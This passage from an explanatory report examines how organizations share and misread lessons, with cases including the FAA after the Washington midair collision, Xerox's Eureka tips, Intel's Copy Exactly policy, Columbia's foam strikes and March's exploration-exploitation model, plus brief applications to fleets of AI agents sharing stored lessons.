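The NTSB's simulation suggests that such equipment would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Their existing alarm gave about 20 seconds' warning and did not indicate where to look. The helicopter pilots carried tablets that could display nearby traffic, but they were probably too busy flying low at night to look at them, and the tablets' sound did not reach their helmets.

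### What the FAA has done since

The FAA acted quickly at the airport. According to its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, the agency closed Route 4 between Hains Point and the Wilson Bridge, ended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes within five miles of the airport, and made agreements requiring military aircraft to broadcast their positions. In January 2026, a new rule permanently barred helicopters from certain areas near the airport except for essential operations. The FAA is also setting up a Safety Integration Office and a single risk management process for the whole agency.

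One item on the list comes close to a full lesson learned. Near Los Angeles, small aircraft circling Van Nuys Airport were setting off collision alarms in airliners heading to Burbank. In 2025 the FAA lowered the Van Nuys traffic pattern by 200 feet as a trial. It made the change permanent after preliminary data indicated fewer alarms. The list includes no comparable before-and-after test of the FAA's new arrangements in Washington.

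The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. Shepardson reported that by September the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The FAA had not committed to requiring ADS-B In, although its administrator had said in July that the agency could impose the requirement without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The FAA told the board it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing them in six.

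A National Academies committee also criticized the FAA in November, finding that it had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or to check whether its corrective actions worked (summarized in Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*). The committee's chairman said the weaknesses existed "both prior to and since the accident".

In December 2026 negotiators from both chambers of Congress announced a bill that would require ADS-B In on most aircraft that already have to broadcast their positions, including military ones. The deadline would be the end of 2031, but Congress had not yet passed the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). The NTSB first recommended requiring the device two decades ago, and pilots may wait five more years for it even if the bill passes.

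The board also asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish every one in a database, which would cost far less. Controllers whose proposals had gone unanswered could then cite the number of encounters, and outsiders could see whether it fell after the FAA changed a route.

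## What happens when a firm copies a practice from one site to another?

A company with many similar sites should find it easier to spread a lesson than the FAA or the armed forces do, because it owns all the sites and can compare their costs. The potential gains are often large. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports that performance differed between otherwise comparable units of the same firm by a factor of two fairly often, and by as much as a factor of ten. Yet General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between divisions, and IBM had limited success transferring new methods for logistics and hardware design.

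### Repair tips at Xerox

Xerox did better by sharing individual repair tips, which are much smaller than a whole practice. Its copier technicians usually work alone at a customer's office, and they spend the most time on faults the manual doesn't cover. In the 1990s the company introduced Eureka, a database of tips written by the technicians. Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, published an account of it in 2002.

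A technician who solved an unlisted fault wrote a tip describing the symptom, cause and repair. Experienced colleagues familiar with that machine checked the tip before it went out to everyone else. The published tip carried the technician's name.

ASRS does the opposite and destroys reporters' names, which makes sense because a pilot who reports a mistake risks punishment. Technicians benefit from being named because reporting a clever repair earns them a reputation among colleagues. A named author also has a good reason to get the tip right, and readers know whom to ask about it.

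The best-known result is a company estimate that Eureka saved Xerox about $100 million. That estimate depends on what the repairs would have cost without the tips, which nobody can observe directly, so the figure is better read as a sign that Xerox was pleased with the system than as a measurement.

Eureka's task was also easier than that of most lessons-learned systems. Copiers of one model are nearly identical, so a repair that works on one will usually work on another, and the next technician to try a tip soon finds out whether it works. A wrong tip can still enter the system, because a technician who replaces a part may jog a loose cable back into place and credit the new part with the fix. But other technicians will try that tip on other machines, and it will fail on most of them.

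*Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) examines how the account of Xerox's technicians changed between Julian Orr's ethnographic study and a later management case study. The technicians Orr studied solved hard problems by comparing experiences and telling each other stories. A company that copied only Xerox's database would therefore leave out part of what the technicians relied on, and might not realize it.

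### Why practices stay where they are

When a good practice doesn't spread, managers tend to blame motivation, saying that divisions are jealous of each other or refuse anything that was "not invented here". Szulanski tested this explanation against several others in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox, Xerox's European subsidiary. For each transfer of a practice, Szulanski sent one questionnaire to the site that had the practice, one to the site that was adopting it and one to a third party. The 271 completed questionnaires covered 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures and methods of costing. Each practice needed the coordinated work of many people, so a repair tip would not have qualified.

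The questionnaires measured the difficulty of a transfer in five ways. One measure covered delays, cost overruns and disappointed expectations. The others covered problems at four stages: before the decision to transfer, between the decision and the first day of use, from then until the results were satisfactory, and after that. The questionnaires also measured nine possible barriers. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, a method that looks for the weights a and b that maximize

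r = corr(a₁y₁ + … + a₅y₅, b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉)

where the y's are the measures of difficulty and the x's are the barriers, all converted to a common scale. The largest possible r was 0.87, so the barriers together were closely related to difficulty. A barrier with a large weight b contributes a lot to that relationship:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the knowledge to recognize, absorb and apply the practice | 0.53 |
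| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two sites have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organization gives little support | 0.10 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient doubts the source's reliability | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is bad at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

The three barriers with the largest weights all concern knowledge rather than willingness. The first is a lack of absorptive capacity. A site with no experience of statistical quality control, for example, can't do much with another site's control charts, however keen its staff are. The second is causal ambiguity, which means that even the people who run the practice can't say which of its features produce the good results.

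The negative weight in the last row seems odd, since it implies that sites with good routines had more trouble. Szulanski's explanation is that the companies reported each transfer four to eight months after the recipient began using the practice, when a site good at keeping practices going may still have been keeping the old one going.

Because of missing answers, the main analysis used only 87 questionnaires. Szulanski repeated it without the measure that had the most missing answers, which raised the number to 142, and the same three barriers had the largest weights. The smaller weights changed, so whether motivation scored 0.18 or 0.10 matters little.

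A more serious problem is how the transfers were selected. Szulanski included only companies that had strong incentives to share practices and were already trying to. Abandoned transfers were hard to find, so the sample contains almost none. If a plant manager refused outright to adopt another plant's methods, there was no transfer to survey. The sample therefore leaves out many of the cases in which motivation mattered most. The study gives good reason to think that goodwill is not enough once two sites have agreed to a transfer, but much less reason to think that a lack of motivation rarely prevents one from starting.

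In an AI fleet, shared training should lower the first of the three large barriers. Causal ambiguity remains, because a model that succeeded without knowing why may write down the wrong reason, and sharing weights with the reader doesn't correct it. The relationship between writer and reader may be worse than between two distant factories, since the instance that wrote the lesson has usually ended and can't answer questions.

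### What pizza stores learned from each other

Szulanski asked people how a transfer had gone, while Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) examined costs in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*. They collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. The stores were all franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners.

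The cost of making a pizza fell significantly as stores gained experience. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners, even though they all shared one brand.

There are at least two explanations for this. Stores with one owner probably have more contact, through shared managers, meetings and phone calls, which would fit Szulanski's finding about relationships. An owner also profits when a practice moves between their own stores, but gains nothing by giving it to someone else's. Contact and incentive go together here, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A similar question arises for AI instances that serve different users, who may not want what they teach an agent to benefit others.

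The researchers also found that what the stores had learned depreciated rapidly. Economists usually model this with a stock of experience K that shrinks a little each week while new production q adds to it:

K_t = λK_{t−1} + q_t

λ is the share of a store's experience that survives from one week to the next. If λ were 0.95, an invented figure, a store that stopped making pizzas would keep about 26 percent (0.95²⁶) of its experience after half a year. So a weekly loss too small to notice can remove most of what a store has learned before the next season.

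Staff turnover is a likely cause in fast food, though changes in equipment or menus would have a similar effect because they make old experience less useful. Writing a lesson down preserves it when staff leave, but doesn't help if new equipment, such as a different oven, makes the lesson out of date.

### Copy everything first

If nobody knows which features of a practice matter, a firm can copy all of them. Intel adopted a strict version of this approach after trouble with earlier chip factories. Until then, its engineers had tried to improve each manufacturing process when moving it from the development line to a factory, perhaps with newer machines or a different recipe. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and the yield, or share of chips that work, took about a year to match the original line's.

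Under Intel's Copy Exactly policy, a new factory reproduces everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers may depart from the original only if copying is physically impossible, as when a European factory has a different supply voltage, or if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit.

The engineers check the match at four levels:

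1. what goes into each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures
2. what comes out of each step, such as the thickness of a film
3. how test structures on the wafer behave
4. how the finished chips perform

If a measurement is off, they have to find the cause rather than adjust something else to compensate, because the adjustment could upset a property that nobody is measuring.

Copying this closely makes faults easier to trace. Suppose a new factory differs from the old one in 20 ways, and any combination of them could be causing a fault. There are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. If it differs in three ways, there are eight. At one of the first lines copied like this, engineers found a subtle fault in the metal wiring of the chips. They reviewed the few known exceptions and looked for copying errors, which left two possible causes. Within a week, a simple experiment had traced the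 fault to a typing error in a recipe. Intel's engineers thought this would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

The first two factories to use the policy matched the yields of the development line. Intel was comparing them with its earlier generations, so other improvements may partly explain the result. Still, the week-long search shows quite directly how copying helps.

Many engineers hated the policy. They expected to tune their own equipment and had always been rewarded for doing so. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from a Stanford entrepreneurship program, the Intel manager who imposed the policy recalls telling a meeting of 21 people that they could vote on it, but "I have 22 votes".

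Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, make a more general case for copying. They argue that a company should explore until it has a business model that works, and only then stabilize it and reproduce it on a large scale. The company copies from a template, a working example that people can inspect. If a new site gets into trouble, its staff can return to the template and look at details that nobody thought to include in a manual. Szulanski and Winter (2002), in *Getting It Right the Second Time*, advise managers to copy the practice exactly, get it running, and only then modify it. According to the article's summary, nearly all attempts at replication fail, which seems too strong given how many chain restaurants there are.

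The evidence for templates is encouraging but not very independent. An eight-year case study at Rank Xerox compared how difficult it was to transfer marketing practices with and without a template, and the results supported the idea that a template helps. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski expected that adapting practices would make them easier to move across borders, but found that it made them significantly harder to move. They analyzed 122 transfers, the same number as in the 1996 study, so they may have used the same data. The difficulty of a transfer may also lead people to adapt the practice, rather than adaptation causing the difficulty.

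A site's survival is a better test of a transfer than how difficult the transfer was, because a transfer can go smoothly and still leave the site with a practice that doesn't suit it. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues examined how departures from the template affected units' chances of survival in a large franchise organization. Their subtitle, "Inaccurate Replication and Failure in Franchise Organizations", indicates that they found departures harmful. Here too, cause and effect are hard to separate, since a store that is losing money has good reason to depart from the template.

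### When should a site adapt?

Exact copying is sometimes wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* gives the example of Western companies that sell shampoo in India, where some experts advise them to use smaller packages. Unlike Intel, these companies know which feature has to change and why, and package size doesn't interact with many other steps in ways that nobody understands.

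Toyota takes a middle course that it calls *yokoten*, roughly "spreading sideways". When one plant improves its process, people from other plants go to see it, work out why it helps and adapt it to their own lines, ideally improving it further. This produces more ideas than Intel's approach but requires staff at each plant who understand the process well. In Szulanski's terms, the receiving plant needs high absorptive capacity and the practice needs low causal ambiguity. Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005), in *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, similarly distinguish replicating principles from replicating templates, and argue that the better method depends on the circumstances.

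The case for copying first is therefore strongest when many parts of a practice interact, nobody knows which ones matter, and the company can make the new site resemble the old one. The original must also be worth copying. Lawrence (2025), in *Replication using templates*, studied a large American retail chain and concluded that, where units or their surroundings are similar, choosing a few high-performing templates matters more than choosing many. Each extra template that store managers studied left them less attention for learning from their own experience with the new practice.

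Adapting from the start makes more sense when the firm knows that a difference between the sites matters, or when the practice is still under development. Even Intel's engineers warned against using Copy Exactly to develop new technology, because development depends on people trying different things.

Another drawback of exact copying is that every site inherits the faults of the original. If the development line has an unnoticed weakness, no factory does things differently enough to reveal it. Intel deals with part of this problem by letting any engineer propose an improvement but requiring a change control board to approve it. All the factories then adopt the change at nearly the same time. This keeps the sites comparable, but a bad change also reaches all of them, so the board's checks have to be good.

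An AI fleet starts out closer to Intel than to Toyota because its instances share the same weights. That should help with troubleshooting. If one instance fails at a task that another completes, the weights can't be the reason, so an engineer can look for the cause in the context, the tools or chance. But the fleet also has Intel's weakness in an extreme form.

### When stored knowledge makes results worse

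All of this assumes that a site benefits from knowing what other sites know. Haas and Hansen (2005), in *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, tested this assumption at Centra, their name for a consulting company with more than 10,000 consultants in the United States. They surveyed the leaders of teams that had bid for contracts, which gave them a sample of 182 bids. Centra won 84 percent of the 80 bids that faced no competition, but only 44 percent of the 102 that did. Their main analysis uses the 102 competitive bids.

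The researchers measured two kinds of help. Team leaders rated how heavily their team had used documents from Centra's databases, such as industry analyses, slides from old projects and descriptions of best practices. They also reported how much help the team had received from colleagues outside the team, an average of 119 hours per competitive bid.

Teams that used more documents were less likely to win. Advice from colleagues made no significant difference on average, but both effects varied with the team's experience of that kind of work and with the number of rival firms:

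| Team's experience | Rivals | More documents | More advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | Better chance | Better chance |
| Low | Many | Worse chance | Better chance |
| High | Many | Much worse chance | Better chance |
| High | Few | Worse chance | Worse chance |

Haas and Hansen explain the pattern by what a team gains and what it gives up. An inexperienced team can learn a lot from colleagues, while an experienced one mostly hears what it already knows and loses time it could have spent on the client's problem. Documents have an additional weakness when there are many rivals, because other consulting firms probably own similar ones and a team that relies on them may submit a proposal much like everyone else's. Colleagues can tailor their advice to the client, and some may attend the presentation.

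The table makes documents look more useful than they were. In its first row, "few" rivals means 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The average was 2.89 and the standard deviation was 2.00, so "few" is slightly below zero, although every bid in the analysis had at least one rival. Documents therefore helped only in a situation that the model extrapolated to and that no team in the sample had faced.

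The size of the effects is also hard to believe. Haas and Hansen give this equation for the probability p of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −3.71C + 1.70E − 1.35CE

C is the use of documents and E is the team's experience, both in standard deviations from the average, with the other variables held at zero. If a team of average experience with an even chance of winning used one standard deviation more documents, its chance would fall from 50 percent to about 2 percent. That drop is too large to be a plausible effect of using old documents.

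A likely reason is that the full model has 18 explanatory variables for only 45 wins and 57 losses. Statisticians often want at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per variable, and this model has 2.5. Models with so few cases per variable tend to overestimate effects. The simple correlation with winning was −0.20 for document use and 0.21 for advice. These modest correlations suggest that the direction of the findings is more trustworthy than the estimated size of the effects.

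The direction could also be misleading if teams with difficult bids searched the databases harder. Haas and Hansen controlled for some signs of this, such as the leader's sales experience and whether the client was already working with a competitor, but they can't rule it out with a survey. Leaders who had lost may also have blamed the documents. Their answers didn't differ significantly from those of leaders still waiting for a result, but only 20 were still waiting, so the comparison could easily have missed a bias.

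Haas and Hansen (2007) later separated three outcomes: time saved, quality of work and signals of competence to the client. Using documents saved time but didn't improve quality. Advice from colleagues improved quality and made the team look competent, but it didn't save time. This helps explain the earlier result, because saved time is worth little if the proposal loses. However, the study also covers 182 sales teams at a consulting company, apparently the same ones, so it re-examines the same evidence rather than replicating the result.

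Oddly, experienced teams kept using material that seems to have hurt them, and Haas and Hansen suspect that they felt obliged to. Centra's performance reviews assessed how much each consultant used the firm's knowledge resources, and team leaders routinely asked whether people had checked the databases. At NASA, most managers ignored the database, but Centra's experience suggests that pushing people to use one is a poor remedy. An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake by treating frequent retrieval as proof that a shared memory works. To find out whether the lessons help, the operator would have to run some tasks without them and compare the results.

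## How do organizations come to adopt wrong lessons?

The documents that seem to have hurt Centra's bids may have been accurate but unhelpful for that kind of work. Organizations also adopt lessons that were false from the start, often after people have honestly reported what happened and drawn a sensible conclusion. The experience they learn from tends to be misleading, because many tasks succeed whatever people do, disasters are too rare to compare with one another, and failed projects become hard to observe.

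### Success that would have come anyway

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organizations use experience, explains that very good times encourage superstitious learning, in which people misjudge what caused an outcome. When a market is booming, only an exceptionally bad routine will fail, so a company credits its success to whatever it happens to be doing, and its early, fairly arbitrary choices become routine. In very bad times every routine fails, so the company keeps switching without finding one that works.

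An organization can easily adopt a wrong lesson by crediting success to a change that had no effect. Suppose a task succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a team tries a new checklist that makes no difference. The chance that the next three attempts all succeed is still 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

| Success rate without the practice | Chance that a useless practice succeeds three times in a row |
|---|---|
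| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 97% |

If 20 teams each tried a different useless practice at the 90 percent rate, about 15 of them could report a perfect record.

Three successes are very weak evidence that a checklist works. Suppose a good checklist would raise the success rate from 90 to 95 percent. Three successes in a row would have a probability of 86 percent with a good checklist and 73 percent with a useless one. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that the checklist works at 54 percent. One failure in a single trial would be more informative, since it is twice as likely with the useless checklist, and would lower the estimate from 50 percent to 33. The team would need roughly 430 tasks with the checklist and 430 without to tell the two checklists apart reliably by the usual statistical conventions.

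People tend to read too much into luck. Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025), in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, ran five experiments in which more than 12,000 people predicted tosses of a fair coin. Whatever their score so far, they should have expected to get 10 of the next 20 tosses right. Instead, each additional correct prediction raised the number they expected to get right by 0.67 to 1.20, depending on the experiment. In most of the experiments, it also made them more willing to bet on themselves. Luck affected people with a good knowledge of probability about as much as everyone else.

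The unlucky participants were further from the right answer than the lucky ones, who expected only slightly more than 10. The difference was clearest with virtual coins, perhaps because people who kept losing began to doubt that the coin was fair. If the same is true at work, an organization may be more likely to drop a sound practice after bad luck than to keep a useless one after good luck.

There is also some evidence from bank management, a setting very different from coin tosses. In the American bank mergers examined in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, an acquisition performed worse the more highly managers rated the success of their previous ones. The effect grew as the managers gained experience. Managers who overrate their old deals may also be worse at choosing new ones, which would produce a similar pattern without superstition. The effect was weaker where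 a bank's experience was more varied and where the bank had written down what it knew, which is a point in favor of lessons-learned systems.

Levitt and March note that organizations, unlike a lone gambler, usually contain people who opposed a decision and feel no need to call it a success, and that new leaders tend to judge earlier results more harshly than their predecessors did. This disagreement helps protect organizations from mistaking failure for success, but it can also keep a bad policy in place, because supporters may blame a failure on not pursuing the policy vigorously enough.

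### One accident, many explanations

Organizations can also draw wrong lessons from rare events, because there may be no second case to check a conclusion against. When the FAA issued its emergency directive after the first 737 MAX crash, for example, it could not tell from one accident whether better instructions for pilots would be enough.

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organizations interpret rare events. They point to a conflict between an organization's need to agree on what happened and its need to be right. An investigation that ends in agreement feels finished, even if other explanations would fit the same facts. None of the methods they observed guarantees valid knowledge.

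Investigators can learn more from a single event by working through what might have happened instead, such as what the same crew would have done in daylight or with a different alarm. Levitt and March consider this useful because people can discuss an imaginary accident without arguing over who is liable for it, but they warn that imaginary evidence introduces errors of its own. They also recommend patience, because an organization that changes its procedures every few weeks never sees enough of any one procedure to judge it and is likely to drift at random.

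Using other people's experience also enlarges the sample, provided that the cases are independent. Suppose three naval staffs report that tropical evacuations need a third more medical supplies, but two of them took the figure from the first one's database entry. The Navy then has only one observation. The U.S. Army's rule that a trend needs multiple sources works only if those sources made their observations independently.

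### Getting good at an inferior method

A lesson can also be wrong even if every measurement behind it is correct. In what Levitt and March call a competency trap, an organization does well with an inferior method, so it uses that method more and gets better at it. It never gains enough experience with the superior method to benefit from switching. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine. Economists disagree about how much better the rival keyboards were, so the keyboard is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

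The evidence that practice lowers costs is much firmer. Research on aircraft factories, beginning in the 1930s, found that the labor needed for each airframe fell as the factory built more of them, roughly according to

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

Here C_1 is the labor cost of the first airframe, C_n is the labor cost of the nth, and a describes how fast that cost falls as the factory builds more. Similar curves fit many other products.

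Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory has built 1,000 units by an old method when a new method appears that is 20 percent cheaper at every level of experience. Let a be 0.3 for both methods. The first unit made by the old method cost $100, and a unit now costs about $12.60. The first unit made by the new method costs $80. The factory would have to build about 900 units by the new method before each one cost less than it would have by the old method. A manager who ran a fair trial of 50 units would conclude that the new method was far more expensive, which would be true during the trial but a poor guide to later costs.

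The trap is weaker when the new method is much better or when people learn it quickly. Levitt and March add that organizations that choose quickly among methods are more likely to fall into it, because they judge each method before anyone has become good at it. A validation test should therefore allow time for practice, especially when adopting the lesson means giving up something people do well.

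### Studying only the winners

Failed companies close and failed managers leave, so people trying to learn what leads to success mostly see those who succeeded. Jerker Denrell showed how this produces false beliefs in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). A risky practice that is unrelated to performance across all companies can appear to improve it when only the survivors are observed.

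Suppose there are 100 bold companies and 100 cautious ones. Half of the bold companies score 90 on some measure of performance and half score 10, while every cautious company scores 50, so both groups average 50. If the companies that score 10 go out of business, an observer a few years later finds 50 bold companies averaging 90 and 100 cautious ones averaging 50, and boldness appears to be the better strategy.

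Krakovsky (2004) describes some of Denrell's real examples in an article for Stanford's business school. Popular business books advise companies to concentrate on one core product because many successful companies have done so, but Denrell notes that Kodak and Xerox were also focused and did poorly. At a seminar, a speaker described successful serial entrepreneurs as persistent and able to win over skeptics. Denrell realized that a person would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since a bad idea loses the most money when its owner won't give up and keeps raising funds for it.

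Denrell's argument shows that the bias can arise, but its size in practice depends on how many failures disappear. Where records of failures survive, people can compare them with the successes, but some don't want to. When Denrell asked a few experts on best practices whether they had studied failures, they said no, because they were interested in success.

A chain that copies its best stores can learn the wrong lessons. Some stores reach the top through luck or a good location. If struggling stores with the same habits have already closed, no stores remain to show that the habits don't help.

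### How foam strikes became acceptable

Shortly after the space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth. Columbia broke apart, and all seven astronauts died.

Foam had been coming off the space shuttle's external tank for two decades before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA's original requirements had ruled out debris that could endanger the crew, and engineers took the early damage seriously. But as shuttles kept returning safely, the board found, engineers and managers gradually came to see foam strikes as inevitable and as a matter of repairs between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam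 came off the same part of the tank as in the Columbia accident and hit one of the booster rockets, and managers approved the next launch without a fix.

So the standard for acceptable damage moved with the results. Levitt and March write that research on organizations commonly assumes that a target follows some average of past achievement. If an organization sets its standard for damage this way, damage that once counted as a violation can become normal after enough safe landings, even though the wing is no stronger.

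Foam had not destroyed a shuttle on any of the 112 flights before Columbia's last, which gave NASA some evidence about the risk. If the risk had been 5 percent per flight, the chance of such a record would have been 0.95¹¹², or about 0.3 percent, so a risk that high was very unlikely. But at a risk of 1 percent, the chance would have been 32 percent, so the record was quite compatible with losing one crew in every hundred flights. NASA could have learned more from the size of the foam pieces and where they hit than from the number of safe landings.

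In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that such missions should count as near misses because luck was critical to their success. They tested the effect of near misses on students and on NASA managers and contractors. In one experiment, participants rated a project manager more favorably, and as more deserving of promotion, when the manager's decisions ended in a near miss than when the same decisions ended in failure.

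Other experiments looked at the participants' own choices. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Their materials for students also included a simulation in which students entered a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. People with near-miss information felt the situation was less risky, were more confident of success, and were more likely to choose the risky option.

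Giving both groups the same failure data is a strength of this design. It is reasonable for people who don't know the odds to become a bit more confident after a near miss, but one more lucky escape should hardly matter if they already have good estimates. The experiments make the board's account more believable because they reproduce the change in judgment in people who had no part in the shuttle program's history. They can't show how much of NASA's decision came from this bias. The managers also had a launch schedule to keep for the International Space Station, which alone gave them a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

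Attention from leaders may help organizations learn from near misses. Design World, an engineering magazine, reports on a study by Madsen, which found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. Columbia launched when NASA was reporting few near misses. NASA still had a record of the foam strikes, so the larger failure was in how people interpreted it.

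### March's model of a shared code

These mechanisms explain how one group comes to believe something false, but not why an organization full of people with different experience fails to correct it. James March, who co-wrote the review on superstitious learning, addressed this with a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). By 2011, the article was the seventh most cited in management and organization studies, according to *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011).

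The model represents reality as m yes-or-no facts, each coded as 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n people has a belief about every fact, coded as 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. These beliefs start out random. The organization also has a code, a shared set of official beliefs that stands for its rules, procedures and norms. The code starts at 0 for every fact. March's simulations used 30 facts and 50 people.

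In each round, beliefs change in two ways.

1. *People learn from the code.* If the code has an opinion on a fact and a person's belief differs from it, the person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁. March calls this socialization.
2. *The code learns from people.* It uses only those whose beliefs match reality on more facts than its own do. If the majority of this better-informed group disagrees with the code on a fact, the code switches to the majority's belief with probability

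1 − (1 − p₂)^k

Here p₂ measures how readily the code learns, and k is the number of people in the group who differ from the code on that fact minus the number who agree. If eight differ and four agree, k is 4, and the probability that the code changes is 94 percent when p₂ is 0.5 and 34 percent when p₂ is 0.1.

March ran each version of the model 80 times and measured knowledge as the share of facts that the code, or the average person, had right. Nobody in the model observes reality. The code improves by copying better-informed people, and people improve by copying the code, but each also picks up the other's mistakes. Eventually everyone agrees with the code on every fact, and beliefs stop changing.

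### Why quick learners can end up knowing less

The organization learned most when people adopted the code slowly and the code learned quickly from them. When people adopted the code quickly, the organization reached its final level of knowledge sooner, but that level was lower.

Quick adoption helps at first, because the code is closer to reality than the average person's beliefs are. It does harm later, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and each belief a person adopts from the code removes one of those disagreements.

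Suppose the code picks up a false belief early because most of the better-informed people happen to be wrong about that fact. About 17 of the 50 people started with the right answer. If p₁ is 0.9 and the code stays wrong for three rounds, each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1³) of still holding it. The right answer has almost certainly vanished from the organization, and the code can never recover it. If p₁ is 0.1, each has a 73 percent chance, so about 12 people would still have the right answer. Some of them may know more than the code overall, in which case the code can learn from them.

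When people adopt an organization's code quickly, the organization does better if the code changes slowly in response to their views. If the code incorporates the views of a few people too early, everyone else will adopt those views before their own can influence the code.

March also mixed quick learners, with a p₁ of 0.9, and slow ones, with a p₁ of 0.1. At any given average speed, the mixed organization ended up with more knowledge than one where everybody learned at the same rate. The quick learners gained most of the knowledge that came from useful disagreement, even though the slow learners supplied most of that disagreement. Until beliefs converged, slow learners knew less than their colleagues, so people who could choose would have little reason to learn slowly.

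An AI fleet that shares lessons resembles the version of March's simulation with quick learners, since an instance can act on a lesson as soon as it retrieves it. Instances of one model also start with much less variety than the 50 people in the simulation.

### Newcomers and a changing world

In the audits of the armed forces, turnover appeared mostly as a cause of forgetting, but in March's model it also has a benefit. In each round, every person leaves with probability p₃, and a newcomer with random beliefs replaces them. Newcomers know less than the people they replace, so turnover lowers average knowledge. But veterans mostly know what the code already contains, and the code can learn more from a newcomer who is occasionally right where it is wrong.

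After 20 rounds, moderate turnover had improved the code when people learned it quickly, because newcomers restored some of the variety that quick learning removes. When people learned it slowly, there was already plenty of variety, and turnover made the code worse.

Turnover matters more if reality changes. March let each fact flip with a probability of 2 percent per round, with p₁ and p₂ both at 0.5. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then declined until it was no better than guessing. By then everyone agreed with the code, so their beliefs could no longer correct it as reality changed. Even a code that was completely correct when it stopped changing would be right about only 56 percent of the facts 50 rounds later. With 10 percent turnover per round, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

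The benefit of turnover depends on whom the organization hires. In March's model, newcomers have random beliefs. If recruiters prefer people who already agree with the organization's code, turnover adds much less variety. The National Guard unit that took over the Opposing Force's role had trained alongside it for ten years, which helped preserve its methods but probably made the unit less likely to challenge them.

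### How far the model can be trusted

The model shows that quick agreement can preserve errors, but it relies on some doubtful assumptions. One is that the code always correctly identifies people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. In a real organization, people gain influence through rank, confidence or a run of good results, and good results may come from luck. The code would then copy some superstitious learners as readily as well-informed ones. Keeping more variety in beliefs would help less, because the organization couldn't tell which dissenters were worth copying.

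People in the model also can't test their beliefs, but the Opposing Force can try a lesson again next month, and a Xerox technician finds out within hours whether a repair works. Either can discover an error even if all their colleagues believe it. The case for slow adoption is therefore strongest for lessons that are hard to check, such as the cause of a rare accident.

March compares mostly final levels of knowledge, which leaves out the harm done by waiting. If a correct lesson would prevent deaths next week, an organization shouldn't delay it to get a better code in several years. In a stable world, the slowest adoption is always best in the model because it leads to the most knowledge in the end. A manager has to estimate the harm from delay some other way. The facts in the model are also independent of one another, whereas in a chip factory one correct change may work only if several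 others accompany it.

Later researchers have simulated people who learn both from one another and from their own trials. Park and Puranam's *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials* found that learning from others can help even when the others know no more to begin with, because it corrects some of the weaknesses of learning by doing. For example, someone who abandons a good method after one unlucky result may return to it after seeing it work for a colleague. In March's model, by contrast, copying removes useful differences.

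Studies of networks have produced conflicting results. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people who worked on a complex problem and copied any contact with a better solution. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but poorly connected groups found better solutions in the long run, much as March would predict. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 similar experiments online with groups of 16 real people. The well-connected groups did better, even on a problem that was supposed to favor slow communication. These participants did not follow the simulation's fixed rules for copying and exploring. They could also judge a solution by how many points it earned, which the 50 people in March's model could not do.

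## Do AI agents make better use of shared lessons than people do?

In March's model, people who learn quickly from a shared code can lock in its mistakes. Some AI researchers see quick sharing mainly as an advantage, because copies of a model could avoid many of the obstacles that keep human organizations from using what they know. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this view. Agents with stored lessons usually do better than agents without them, sometimes by around ten percentage points. But they also receive lessons that don't apply, and they often don't use the lessons they receive. None of the studies below gave the same lessons to people and to agents, so this section has to compare the two one cause of failure at a time.

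### The case for copies

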